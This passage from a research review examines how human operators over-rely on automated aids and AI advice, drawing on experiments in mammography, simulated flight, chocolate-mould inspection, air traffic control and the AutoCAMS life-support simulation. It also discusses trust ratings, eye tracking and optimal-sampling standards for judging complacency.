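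The readers without the software may also have been readier to recall patients in general. They recalled more patients of every kind, including those with cancers the software had marked correctly and healthy patients, of whom they recalled 14% compared with 10% in the other group. Neither difference was significant, but both are consistent with such a tendency. It is unlikely to explain everything, since the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones.

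The readers' errors may also reflect a habit of finding unmarked images reassuring, which had worked reasonably well in the earlier clinical trial. All 20 readers with the software had taken part in that trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

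### Omissions and commissions in a flight task

In a 1999 comparison by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, difficulty was much less of a problem. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

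Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student could therefore catch any error by looking elsewhere on the same screen.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The events were easy to notice for people watching the instruments, so missing them is stronger evidence against the aid than missing faint cancers or tiny fractures would be.

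The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, a commission error rate of about 65%, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press article in Aviation Today, compares this rate with the 41% and concludes that people did better when the computer was silent than when it misinformed them. That is true of the raw rates, but only the 41% can be compared with unaided performance, because students without the aid received no instructions to follow.

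The chocolate task allows a baseline for commission errors, since an inspector can reject an intact mould whatever the AI reports. Participants rejected fewer than 3% of intact moulds after a correct "okay" and under 10% after a false alarm. The rate was much higher in the flight task, partly because only obedience to a wrong instruction counted as a commission error, and probably also because a joystick task competed for attention. The inspectors had no other task, and the box showed them exactly where to check.

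High reported trust does not explain the students' errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students estimated about 81%, and they still missed events that it did not announce. Aviation Today describes a similar mismatch between belief and behavior among professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they later said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

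As in the chocolate experiments, the aid was useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid did harm on six events and helped on the rest, so researchers had to look at both the six and the total to see its full effect.

In a second experiment, Skitka found that training students about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, again with an imperfect aid. Those whose training explained both types of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The number of missed events did not change, so people who learn to question an aid's instructions may still fail to check for events it does not report. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify each instruction, or displaying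 the word "Verify" beside it had no significant effect on either type of error.

### Why speed is difficult to interpret

On correct detections in Experiment 2, highlights reduced the average response time from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds. Participants could have been faster because they quickly checked the highlighted area or because they blindly accepted the detection. Only the low error rate on false alarms makes blind acceptance unlikely for most participants.

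Unchanged response times can also hide the effect of highlights. Müller and colleagues expected people to answer faster on trials with misplaced highlights, but the times hardly changed, while the error rate rose by 25 points in Experiment 2. Time spent looking at the empty box had offset the shorter search elsewhere.

Average response times also combine searches that find a fault with longer ones that do not. If highlights make people give up sooner, the average falls, but if people also find fewer faults, more of the searches are the longer kind and the average rises again. Researchers could separate these effects by reporting the times for correct and incorrect answers on each trial type.

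Comparing individual participants is more informative. In Experiment 2, people who often passed moulds with misplaced highlights tended to do so quickly, as would be expected if they stopped looking after finding no fault in the highlighted area. Müller and colleagues found no sign of anyone blindly accepting the AI's verdict. Experiment 1 did not show the relationship between speed and errors, perhaps because some of its faults were much harder to spot than others.

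How quickly people agree may also depend on how reliable the advice is. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (2018) tested aids prone either to misses or to false alarms in a simulated baggage screening task. People reported targets faster when they used the aid prone to misses. If such an aid rarely raises a false alarm, people have more reason to trust it when it reports a target, so quick agreement could reflect good judgement. Neither response times nor accuracy showed that one kind of AI error was generally more disruptive than the other. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines both trust in and dependence on these two kinds of aid in a simulated drone collision task.

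Some researchers have used the speed of agreement as a measure of trust. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) did so with physicians who read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, 220 radiologists and physicians in internal or emergency medicine each evaluated eight cases. They received either local explanations, which highlighted areas of the X-ray, or global ones, which showed similar images from earlier cases. The AI was about as accurate as experts.

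Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected both diagnostic performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of its influence. This is a good reason to measure behaviour as well as ask people for their opinions. But trust is usually defined as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so how quickly a physician agrees with the AI is only indirect evidence of trust. Speed is especially hard to interpret when researchers compare kinds of explanation. A highlight on the relevant part of an X-ray may be quicker to check than a set of earlier images, so a physician could agree sooner without trusting the AI more.

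Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, warned in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) about relying "too much on whatever the computer tells us". To use speed as evidence of overreliance, researchers would have to compare how quickly people agree with correct and incorrect advice, and how often they accept each. If an explanation speeds up agreement with correct advice and helps people reject incorrect advice, it has probably made checking easier. If people agree faster with both and accept more incorrect advice, they are either checking less or finding the wrong explanations convincing.

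## Where inspectors look, and what they say they trust

Response times show how long an inspector spent on a mould but not what she was doing. She might have searched the chocolate for all three seconds, or spent one of them looking at an empty red box. Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements in both chocolate experiments to tell such cases apart.

Participants rested their chins on a support while an infrared tracker measured the direction of one eye 1,000 times a second. Eyes cross an image in quick jumps (saccades) and take in most of the detail during the pauses between them (fixations). The researchers assigned each fixation to the fault, the highlight or the rest of the mould. An area's dwell time is the total length of the fixations in it. Dwell times add up to a little less than the response time because they exclude saccades and the fixation already under way when the mould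 appeared.

The researchers made no predictions about eye movements, so these analyses are exploratory, but the main results appeared in both experiments. In Experiment 1, 29 of the 30 participants had usable eye-movement records.

### Why misplaced highlights did not save time

Müller and colleagues expected misplaced highlights to make people faster and less accurate, but only accuracy changed. The table shows how long participants spent on the parts of the mould outside the fault and the highlight, along with their total response time. Each arrow goes from the average with black-box AI to the average with XAI.

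| Trial type | Experiment | Time on the rest of the mould (s) | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced highlight | 1 | 1.2 → 0.7 | 1.6 → 1.7 |
| Misplaced highlight | 2 | 2.6 → 1.6 | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| AI false alarm | 1 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| AI false alarm | 2 | 3.9 → 2.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |

In Experiment 2, participants spent one second less searching the rest of the mould with a misplaced highlight than with none, but their response time fell by only 0.2 seconds, which was not a significant change. They presumably spent most of the other 0.8 seconds inspecting the highlighted area, where the chocolate was sound. In Experiment 1, they searched the rest for half a second less and still answered no faster.

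The same subtraction helps to explain why answers to false alarms did become faster. Inspecting the empty box again seems to have taken roughly 0.7 or 0.8 seconds. But people search intact moulds for longer. With black-box AI in Experiment 2, they spent 3.9 seconds on the rest of the mould, against 2.6 seconds when there was a fault to find. The box therefore saved more time on the longer search, while taking about the same time to inspect in both cases.

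Dwell times don't record the order in which participants looked at things. A participant may have looked at the box first and then glanced around, or scanned a row of bars on the way to it. The totals show only that participants spent less time searching outside the box.

When the AI misses a fault, no box appears in either block, so these trials allow a useful comparison. In Experiment 2, participants searched these moulds for as long in the XAI block as in the other block, and looked at the fault as often. Both measures should have dropped if a system capable of highlighting faults had led participants to accept "okay" blindly. This is firmer evidence than the error rates, where the difference between the blocks was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

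### How often people looked at the fault

A shorter search does harm only if it makes people miss the fault. Müller and colleagues therefore counted the trials in which a participant fixated the area around the fault at least once. The table gives the percentage of such trials, again with black-box AI before the arrow and XAI after it. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Trial type | Fault fixated, Exp. 1 (% of trials) | Fault fixated, Exp. 2 (% of trials) |
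|---|---|---|
| Correct detection | 85.6 → 98.4* | 73.5 → 93.9* |
| Misplaced highlight | 85.8 → 75.5* | 74.9 → 53.6* |
| AI miss | 83.9 → 83.9 | 68.9 → 68.4 |

When highlights were misplaced, the share of trials in which participants looked at the fault fell by about as much as the error rate rose. The changes were 10.3 and 10.2 percentage points in Experiment 1, and 21.3 and 24.8 in Experiment 2. These averages can't show whether both changes came from the same trials, but their similar size suggests that the extra errors probably arose mostly because people never looked at the fault. If people had looked at it as often as before but missed it or dismissed it as harmless, errors would have risen without a drop in fixations.

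In Experiment 2, highlighting correct detections raised the share of trials with a fixation on the fault by about 20 percentage points but cut errors by about 31, so drawing people's eyes to the fracture can't account for all of the improvement. A box around a small area also encourages a closer look, which helps with a tiny fracture, and it may lead people who are unsure to answer "faulty". Eye-movement data can't distinguish between these two effects.

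A fixation near the fault also does not prove that someone examined it. Müller and colleagues counted any fixation within a square 100 pixels wide, nearly the width of three chocolate bars, so a person looking at the neighbouring bar could be counted as looking at the fault. A person could also see the fault without being counted, because people can notice things slightly to the side of where they are looking. With XAI in Experiment 2, participants fixated the fault in 93.9% of correct detections but answered correctly in 98.1%. In at least 4% of these trials, they discarded the mould without a recorded fixation on the fracture. Some may have seen the fracture while looking near it, some may already have had their eyes on it when the mould appeared, and a few may have accepted the AI's answer without checking.

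### Justified and non-justified decisions

Eye movements can also help show whether an inspector who discards a mould with a misplaced highlight found the real fault or blindly accepted the AI's verdict. Müller and colleagues sorted every decision on these trials by whether the participant had first looked at relevant evidence.

| Decision on a misplaced highlight | Justified | Non-justified |
|---|---|---|
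| "Faulty" (correct) | Looked at the fault | Never looked at the fault |
| "Okay" (omission error) | Searched the rest of the mould after looking at the empty box | Did not search the rest of the mould |

Someone who accepts verdicts blindly should make non-justified "faulty" decisions, and someone who checks only the highlight should make non-justified "okay" decisions. Both kinds were rare in Experiment 1. They were more common in Experiment 2, where the fractures were hard to find, but most participants still made justified decisions in most trials.

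The label "justified" is stronger than the method supports, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It required only a single fixation. An inspector who looked at the empty box, glanced at one other bar and passed the mould would count as having justified her decision, although she had left about 79 bars unexamined.

The label is also more lenient toward "okay" decisions than toward decisions to discard. One look at a fracture can be enough reason to discard a mould, but one look at a sound bar is hardly a reason to pass it. The low number of non-justified "okay" decisions therefore shows that people rarely stopped at the box, but not that they searched well. The large number of missed fractures suggests that many searches were inadequate.

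### A gradual spread between people

To find out how far people searched, Müller and colleagues calculated the average time each participant spent on the rest of the mould when the highlight was misplaced. The average for the whole group was 1.6 seconds. Most participants fell somewhere between stopping at the highlight and searching until time ran out. A few cut their search very short and a few searched at length, but there was no clear gap between them and the rest, so the participants did not form two distinct groups.

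If anything, the spread was more gradual in Experiment 2. This is a little surprising, since harder faults make a full search less rewarding and might have led more people to abandon it entirely. Müller and colleagues instead found that people generally shifted towards deciding on less evidence. They connect this with earlier research in which people checked an aid less when checking was complex, time was short or they had other tasks.

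However, these figures are averages over each person's trials, so a gradual spread between people is compatible with one person's searches varying sharply from trial to trial. Someone who stops at the empty box on half the trials and searches thoroughly on the other half will have a middling average, just like someone who always searches for a moderate time. Plotting the search times of individual trials would help to distinguish these two patterns.

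Some evidence suggests that people do use distinct strategies. In another study by Müller's group, a mould could contain several faults, and the XAI highlighted only some of them. A small subset of participants stopped looking for others once one was highlighted.

### A similar trade-off among air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers divide their time in a similar way. They watch for pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together, and a conflict detection tool alerts them to pairs it has identified. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain cases in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft lost their required separation even though the tool was working as designed. Based on an eye-tracking study in the field, they suggest that controllers may have to trade time spent looking for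 conflicts themselves against time spent examining those the tool presents.

The chocolate data show the same pattern, with inspectors looking longer at the box and less at the other bars. In air traffic control, alerts could draw a controller's eyes away from the rest of the screen even when every alert deserves attention, because a controller can look at only one part of the screen at once. Lundberg and colleagues present this trade-off as a possible cause of the Swedish incidents, not an established one.

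In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that malfunctioned in one simulated conflict. Controllers detected this conflict better without the aid than with it, and the researchers linked the missed conflicts to fewer fixations on the radar display.

### Looking at a fault and passing the mould

People often blame complacency when someone misses a target that a computer has failed to mark. Alberdi et al. (2009) describe complacency as operators abdicating their responsibility to the automated support. Fewer fixations would fit that explanation, but some people look at the evidence and still make mistakes.

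The chocolate experiments contain signs of this. In the XAI block of Experiment 2, participants looked at the fracture in 68.4% of the moulds that the AI had wrongly called "okay", but they gave the right answer in only 49.1%. So in at least about 19% of these trials, participants looked at or near the fracture and still passed the mould. Some were probably looking at a neighbouring bar, and a faint fracture is easy to miss even for someone looking straight at it. The AI's "okay" may also have led some to dismiss what they saw. The experiment does not show how often each happened, because participants reported only their decision, not what they had noticed.

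The problem is easier to study when the evidence is unmistakable and a person has to request it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used AutoCAMS, a simulation with both properties.

### The AutoCAMS task

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Normally it runs by itself. When something breaks, such as a valve that sticks open or a faulty sensor, a red warning light comes on. The operator has to work out the cause and order the matching repair, which takes a minute. If she orders the wrong one, the light stays red and she has to control the system by hand until she gets it right. Meanwhile, she must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

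An automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading is hidden until she clicks on it and then stays visible for ten seconds. Each fault has its own pattern of symptoms, and two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the most complex ones, the operator also has to intervene in the system and watch the effect. The computer logs every click, so researchers know which readings she opened before she ordered a repair.

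Fifty-six engineering students took part in the first experiment. Fourteen worked without an aid, and 42 used one of three versions of it. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. All the students had learned to diagnose the faults in a session of several hours and had passed a test. Those with the aid knew it was highly reliable but not perfect, and the researchers had told them to check its diagnoses.

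At the start of the main experiment, every student diagnosed six faults unaided. On the next 18 faults, students with an aid received a correct diagnosis every time, and they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings needed to verify it. Over time, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they did not cut back on the necessary ones. They checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex ones. On the most complex faults, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the interventions.

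The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the 19th fault students diagnosed with it, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students working without an aid identified it correctly. The version of the aid made no significant difference.

Seven of those 18 students did not open all the necessary readings, a lapse in checking that is familiar from cases of blind acceptance. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the repair it proposed.

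### What the processing times revealed

Manzey and colleagues compared how long students who caught the aid's error and students who missed it spent on each reading. The two groups spent similar amounts of time while the aid was right. When it was wrong, the students who rejected its diagnosis slowed down sharply, while those who accepted it kept to their usual pace.

The researchers concluded that many of these students had probably kept doing the checks without paying attention to the results. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They thought it less likely that the students had misunderstood the readings or explained them away, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

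The students who slowed down may have done so because they had already noticed a contradiction, so an operator told to spend longer on each reading would not necessarily catch more errors. Students who kept the same pace may also have noticed an odd value and dismissed it at once. AutoCAMS recorded clicks but not eye movements, so it shows that a student opened a reading but not that she looked at it.

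Manzey and colleagues themselves considered the result inconclusive. To find out what operators had taken in, they needed to ask them.

### Asking people what they had just seen

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students, all of whom used the most automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The student then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings she had opened, and how the critical values related to one another. By comparing these answers with the log, the researchers could distinguish three ways a student might come to accept the wrong diagnosis: she didn't check everything, she checked everything but wasn't aware of the results, or she noticed the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

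Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen: three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it was much lower, and one could not recall how two critical values compared. Only the fifth knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he followed the aid anyway but could give no clear reason.

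Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had opened, so the questions were not unreasonably difficult. The contrast is striking, but one side of it rests on four people. The decision may also have affected what students remembered. A student who had just endorsed a diagnosis might remember a normal value because she believed nothing was wrong with the nitrogen, even if she had briefly noticed the low value.

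Still, the recall answers and the processing times are consistent with each other and with other research. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their flight management system's mode indicator but still made errors about the mode. They also cite Duley and colleagues (1997), who superimposed the display of an automated task on another display, so that operators could not miss a failure merely because they were looking at the other display. Duley and colleagues still found an effect similar to the one in AutoCAMS.

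In visual inspection, eye tracking is therefore better evidence that an inspector didn't check something than that she did. If she never looks near a fault that is hard to see from a distance, she almost certainly hasn't checked it. If she does look, she may have examined it or only glanced over it out of habit. Judging by her eye movements, an operator like the 11 students in the first AutoCAMS experiment would seem to be a conscientious checker, and the researchers would have classed her decisions as justified.

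These cases also complicate the idea of blind acceptance. The students carried out every step and consulted the evidence before adopting the aid's diagnosis, but the evidence influenced their decision no more than if they had left it unopened. Whether this counts as overreliance depends on whether good use of an aid is judged by the information people collect or by how they use it.

In AutoCAMS, students who had already seen the aid fail accepted a later wrong diagnosis less often. Half of the 88 students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and two of these 44 accepted the wrong one at the end. Among the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, nine accepted it. Whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final error made no significant difference. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency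 affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

### What trust ratings add

Müller and colleagues observe that most studies of how people use XAI have relied solely on users' subjective ratings. The chocolate experiments instead measured performance and gaze, and did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI. Gaze is a form of behaviour, so it is evidence of trust only if trust guides where people look, though Müller and colleagues describe eye tracking as a useful tool for assessing trust.

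Reichenbach and colleagues measured both. Before each half-hour block and at the end of the session, students rated how trustworthy they found the aid on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". The researchers made this one of 18 questions about various parts of the system so that students would not guess its purpose and answer accordingly.

Two groups worked through four blocks, or 20 correct diagnoses, before the aid's final error. In the group that had seen no earlier failure, trust was high after training, rose further over the first three blocks, and dropped sharply after the error. In the other group, an error at the start of the session caused a steep fall in trust. Trust then recovered slowly as the aid made correct diagnoses, and fell again, by less, after the second error.

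Students who had experienced the early error opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and this difference persisted throughout. Neither group's checking changed significantly from block to block, even though trust recovered in the first group and rose in the second. Someone who had tracked only the trust ratings would have expected both groups to check less over time.

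The group that had seen the aid fail trusted it less and checked it more, so trust and checking were at least partly related. This link did not appear in the changes over time. However, everyone had been told to check every diagnosis, and almost everyone did so almost completely, which left little room for checking to change. A moderate effect of trust on checking could easily have gone undetected.

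Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo reported a closer relationship in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007), where people monitored a system less well as their trust in it increased. Differences between tasks fit Lee and See's account, in which circumstances determine how far people act on their trust. An instruction to check every diagnosis is one such circumstance.

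The wording of the questions also limits what ratings can show. A question about trust in "the assistance system" produces one rating for the whole aid. An inspector using XAI might think its verdicts are excellent and its boxes erratic, or the reverse, and how she treats an empty box should depend on which she thinks. A single rating combines her opinions of the verdicts and the boxes. It also covers a whole block of work, while overreliance may occur on only a few items in that block.

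### High trust with careful checking

In AutoCAMS, high trust went together with careful work more often than not, although it is sometimes taken as a warning sign in itself. Of the 22 students who had received 20 correct diagnoses without a failure, 19 rejected the wrong one that followed, even though the group trusted the aid more than at the start. Those who rejected it had expected the aid to be right, but they checked the readings anyway and changed their minds when the readings did not match the diagnosis.

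Checking can even produce trust. An inspector who has compared a few hundred verdicts with the chocolate and found nearly all of them correct has good reason to rate the AI highly. A colleague who has accepted the same verdicts without looking might give the same rating on a questionnaire, but she has no independent grounds for it. Only the inspector who checks would be likely to notice if the AI began to miss fractures.

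Low trust doesn't guarantee a thorough search either. An inspector who passes a mould because she sees no fault inside the red box has stopped trusting the AI's verdict, at least for that mould. If the fault is elsewhere, more trust might have kept her searching until she found it.

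## Why overreliance cannot be judged without a standard of optimal sampling

Researchers can use eye movements to measure how much of an image an inspector searched, but not how much she should have searched. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this problem in a 2000 paper, and Moray returned to it in 2003. They wrote about operators who supervise automated equipment, for example by watching gauges that a computer normally keeps within limits. Researchers had called such operators complacent for missing automation failures. Moray and Inagaki replied that even an operator who monitors as well as possible will miss some.

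### Why good monitoring misses failures

An operator can read only one display at a time, so she should look most often where a look is most likely to be useful. A reliable aid seldom fails, so the best strategy is to check it only occasionally. Even an operator who follows this strategy will miss some failures, because they come and go between checks. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the operator checked less often than the best strategy requires, not just that she missed a failure.

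Suppose a warning light on an automated pump stays on for ten seconds and then goes out. One operator looks at it every 20 seconds, which is as often as she can without neglecting more important displays, and sees about half of the warnings. A colleague who looks once a minute sees about one in six. If the pump fails only once during a shift, the colleague has a better than even chance of doing at least as well as she does. Counting detections over a few shifts could not tell the two operators apart, but recording how often each looked at the light would show the difference at once.

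Moray called an operator complacent if she samples less often than is optimal, eutactic if she samples at the optimal rate, and sceptical if she samples more often. By these definitions, someone who never looks at a perfectly reliable process is eutactic. A sceptical operator may catch every failure of the automation while her other work suffers, and a study that scored only how many failures each operator caught would rank her first.

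Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame implied in calling an operator "complacent". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Even a conscientious operator will miss failures if she has more displays than anyone could watch.

### The sampling theorem as a standard

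The optimum has to come from somewhere other than the operator's own behaviour. Moray and Inagaki proposed the sampling theorem, a result from information theory about how many separate readings it takes to capture a continuously changing signal. If the signal contains no frequency above some limit, readings at twice that frequency or more are enough to reconstruct it. (Strictly, the rate must be slightly more than twice the limit.)

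If a gauge's needle takes at least ten seconds to swing up, down and back again, its highest frequency is 0.1 cycles per second, so an operator should look at it 0.2 times per second, or once every five seconds. If she looked only once every ten seconds, she might see the needle at the same point of its swing each time and believe it was standing still.

The same arithmetic shows when a panel needs more looks than an operator can make. Three gauges with highest frequencies of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 cycles per second need 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 looks per second, or 0.8 in total. An operator who needs one second for each look can keep up. A fourth gauge as fast as the third would raise the total to 1.3 looks per second, and she would have to undersample at least one gauge.

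The engineer and psychologist John Senders had compared people with this standard in 1964. His observers watched a panel of gauges whose needles moved irregularly, each with its own highest frequency, and reported when a needle went beyond its limits. With practice, they looked more often at the faster gauges, roughly in proportion to the frequencies. But they looked at the slowest gauges more often than the theorem requires (scepticism, in Moray's terms) and at the fastest ones less often (complacency).

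These departures may be reasonable. People forget a reading after a while, so they may need to look again at a slow gauge even though the needle has hardly moved. On a fast gauge, they can see how quickly the needle is moving as well as where it is, and the theorem requires only half as many readings if each one includes the speed. So the right standard depends on what an observer can remember and what she can see in one glance.

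A more serious problem is that in many real tasks, nobody knows the signal's highest frequency. Senders generated his own signals and could limit their frequencies, but a factory valve may behave steadily for months and then jam. Such an abrupt change contains frequencies with no upper limit, so the theorem gives no finite sampling rate.

The theorem is also stricter than most operators need, because it concerns reconstructing the entire signal. An operator often needs to know only whether the needle has left the safe range. She can safely ignore a slow needle in the middle of that range for some time, but should watch it closely as it nears the edge.

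### The price of a look

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines, objected for a different reason: the theorem doesn't account for what an operator gives up by looking or what the information is worth. In a 1970 paper on how often a supervisor should sample, he treated the problem as an economic one, in which an operator should look again when the expected benefit of fresh information exceeds what the operator gives up to get it.

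In a simplified model, each look causes a loss of *c*, failures occur at an average rate of *f* per second, and each failure causes a loss of *k* for every second until the operator discovers it. If she looks every *T* seconds, the looks cause a loss of *c/T* per second. A failure goes undiscovered for half an interval on average, so the delays cause a loss of about *fkT/2* per second. Looking more often increases the first loss and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*c/fk*).

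Suppose an operator loses one point each time she checks the aid and one point for every second that a failure goes undiscovered. If the aid fails every 200 seconds on average, she should check it every 20 seconds. If it becomes four times as reliable and fails every 800 seconds on average, she should check it every 40 seconds. An observer who didn't know the scoring might conclude that she had become complacent because she checked half as often, although she had adjusted correctly to a more reliable aid.

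Economists have reached a similar conclusion about planning. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, modelled people who can process only a limited amount of information and must decide which events to think through in advance. They give less thought to less likely events, so they are unprepared if a rare one happens. This follows from how they divide their attention and does not depend on their being careless.

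A standard based on costs also has a weakness, because almost any behaviour is optimal for some set of costs. A researcher who chose the costs after seeing the data could excuse an operator who never looked or condemn one who looked constantly. The researcher therefore has to take the costs from the task or the instructions and fix them before seeing the data.

### A cost model for a flight simulation

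Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson developed a standard of optimal sampling in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a chapter of IFIP's *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). They applied it to their replication of a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had inferred complacency mainly from the failures participants missed.

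The participants had three equally important tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, operated eight pumps to keep the fuel in two tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons, and monitored four engine gauges. Automation normally corrected any abnormal gauge reading. When it failed, participants had ten seconds to step in before the gauge reset itself, and nobody told them if they had missed the failure.

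Bagheri and Jamieson gave each task an error score between zero and one. For the gauges, it was the share of automation failures that a person overlooked. For the other two tasks, it was the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel spent outside its limits. To estimate how each score falls as people look more often, they ran a pilot study in which a metronome signaled when participants should look at a display. They then calculated which division of looks among the three displays gave the lowest total score, assuming at most one look per second.

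The model's best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. This strategy barely changed whether the automation corrected 87.5% of the abnormal gauges or only 56.25%. Because the model assumes that people never look away from the screen, even to find a key, the researchers used its solution as a reference point and did not expect anyone to reach it.

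This result follows from how the model counts errors, although it seems to contradict the idea that a reliable aid needs less frequent checking. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The more reliable automation left two for the participant to catch, and the less reliable automation left seven. The model measures the share of failures that a person overlooks, so overlooking both of the two counts the same as overlooking all seven. Failures occur at random in either case, and catching a given share of them takes about the same rate of checking.

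If each missed failure carried a fixed penalty instead, ignoring the less reliable gauges completely would incur three and a half times the penalty of ignoring the more reliable ones, and the reliable gauges would deserve fewer looks. The share of failures missed would also not suit every aid as a measure. By that measure, automation that failed once a year would need the same vigilance, because missing that one failure would mean missing 100% of them. Bagheri and Jamieson defend their choice on the grounds that they had told participants the tasks were equally important. They also acknowledge that the model includes the effort of "looking for nothing" only indirectly, as time away from the other displays.

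Twenty-four people completed twelve blocks each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. One group always had the more reliable automation, another always had the less reliable automation, and for the rest, reliability alternated from block to block. The group that always had the more reliable automation detected the smallest share of failures and looked at the gauges least. Its sampling of the gauges was significantly worse than the model's optimum.

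This group was complacent about the gauges by Moray's definition, at least at first. Bagheri and Jamieson concede that their data are consistent with this reading, but they think the participants were learning to divide their attention better. Complacency should grow as people get used to reliable automation, they argue, but the group's sampling worsened over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable to that of the others.

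Their conclusion adds a condition to Moray's definition, which compares sampling with an optimum and requires no particular trend. The participants could have been complacent in the early blocks and eutactic later. The statistical support for the improvement is also modest, because the change in overall cost across blocks was not significant when all groups were combined (p = 0.09). Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with steadily increasing neglect, and it contrasts with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

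The reliable group still had a lower detection rate than the other groups after its sampling had caught up. People may have looked at the gauges without taking in what they saw. The difference may also be due to chance, since each block had only two failures and missing one lowers a person's detection rate by 50 percentage points. The detection rates alone would not have shown that sampling had improved.

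Participants in every group tended to look at the joystick task less often than was optimal under the model, and at the fuel task more often, although neither task was automated. People can therefore undersample a display for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine. Even if a study proved that participants undersampled the automated gauges, a researcher would need to compare their sampling with manual work before attributing the shortfall to the automation.

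Bagheri and Jamieson also acknowledge that they estimated the cost curves from few participants and assumed that people look at regular intervals, although a sensible operator would check the fuel more often as it approaches a limit. Their most awkward finding is that someone who followed the optimal strategy would catch almost every malfunction even without the automation. This makes it doubtful that the gauges needed automating, and therefore that results from this task apply to work in which people need the aid.

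### Counting the readings needed for a diagnosis

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a different method in 2008, with the same kind of simulated life-support system as the later AutoCAMS experiments. They counted the readings an operator needs to verify each diagnosis and called operators complacent if they opened fewer.

The 24 participants checked less than full verification required. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked least, although some who had checked too little did not follow it. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely.

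This clearly improved on counting errors, because the researchers could identify incomplete checking even when the aid was right. But the number of readings needed for certainty is a standard of thoroughness, and it is optimal only if certainty is worth the time it takes. By Moray's argument, the optimum depends on the chance that the aid is wrong, the harm a wrong diagnosis would do and what the operator could have done instead of checking, none of which is included in a count of necessary readings.

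In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses, and a wrong repair wasted at least a minute. If the lost minute were the only harm, a check that always exposed the error would save about three seconds per diagnosis on average. An operator who needed longer than that to open and read the values would lose time by checking every diagnosis. A wrong repair did other harm in the task too, so checking was worth more than this, but nobody calculated how much more.

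It may also be best to check only some of the readings. If one reading would expose most of the errors the aid is likely to make, opening it could be worthwhile even when opening three more is not. An operator who consistently opened only that reading would count as complacent by the standard of full verification but might be eutactic by Moray's.

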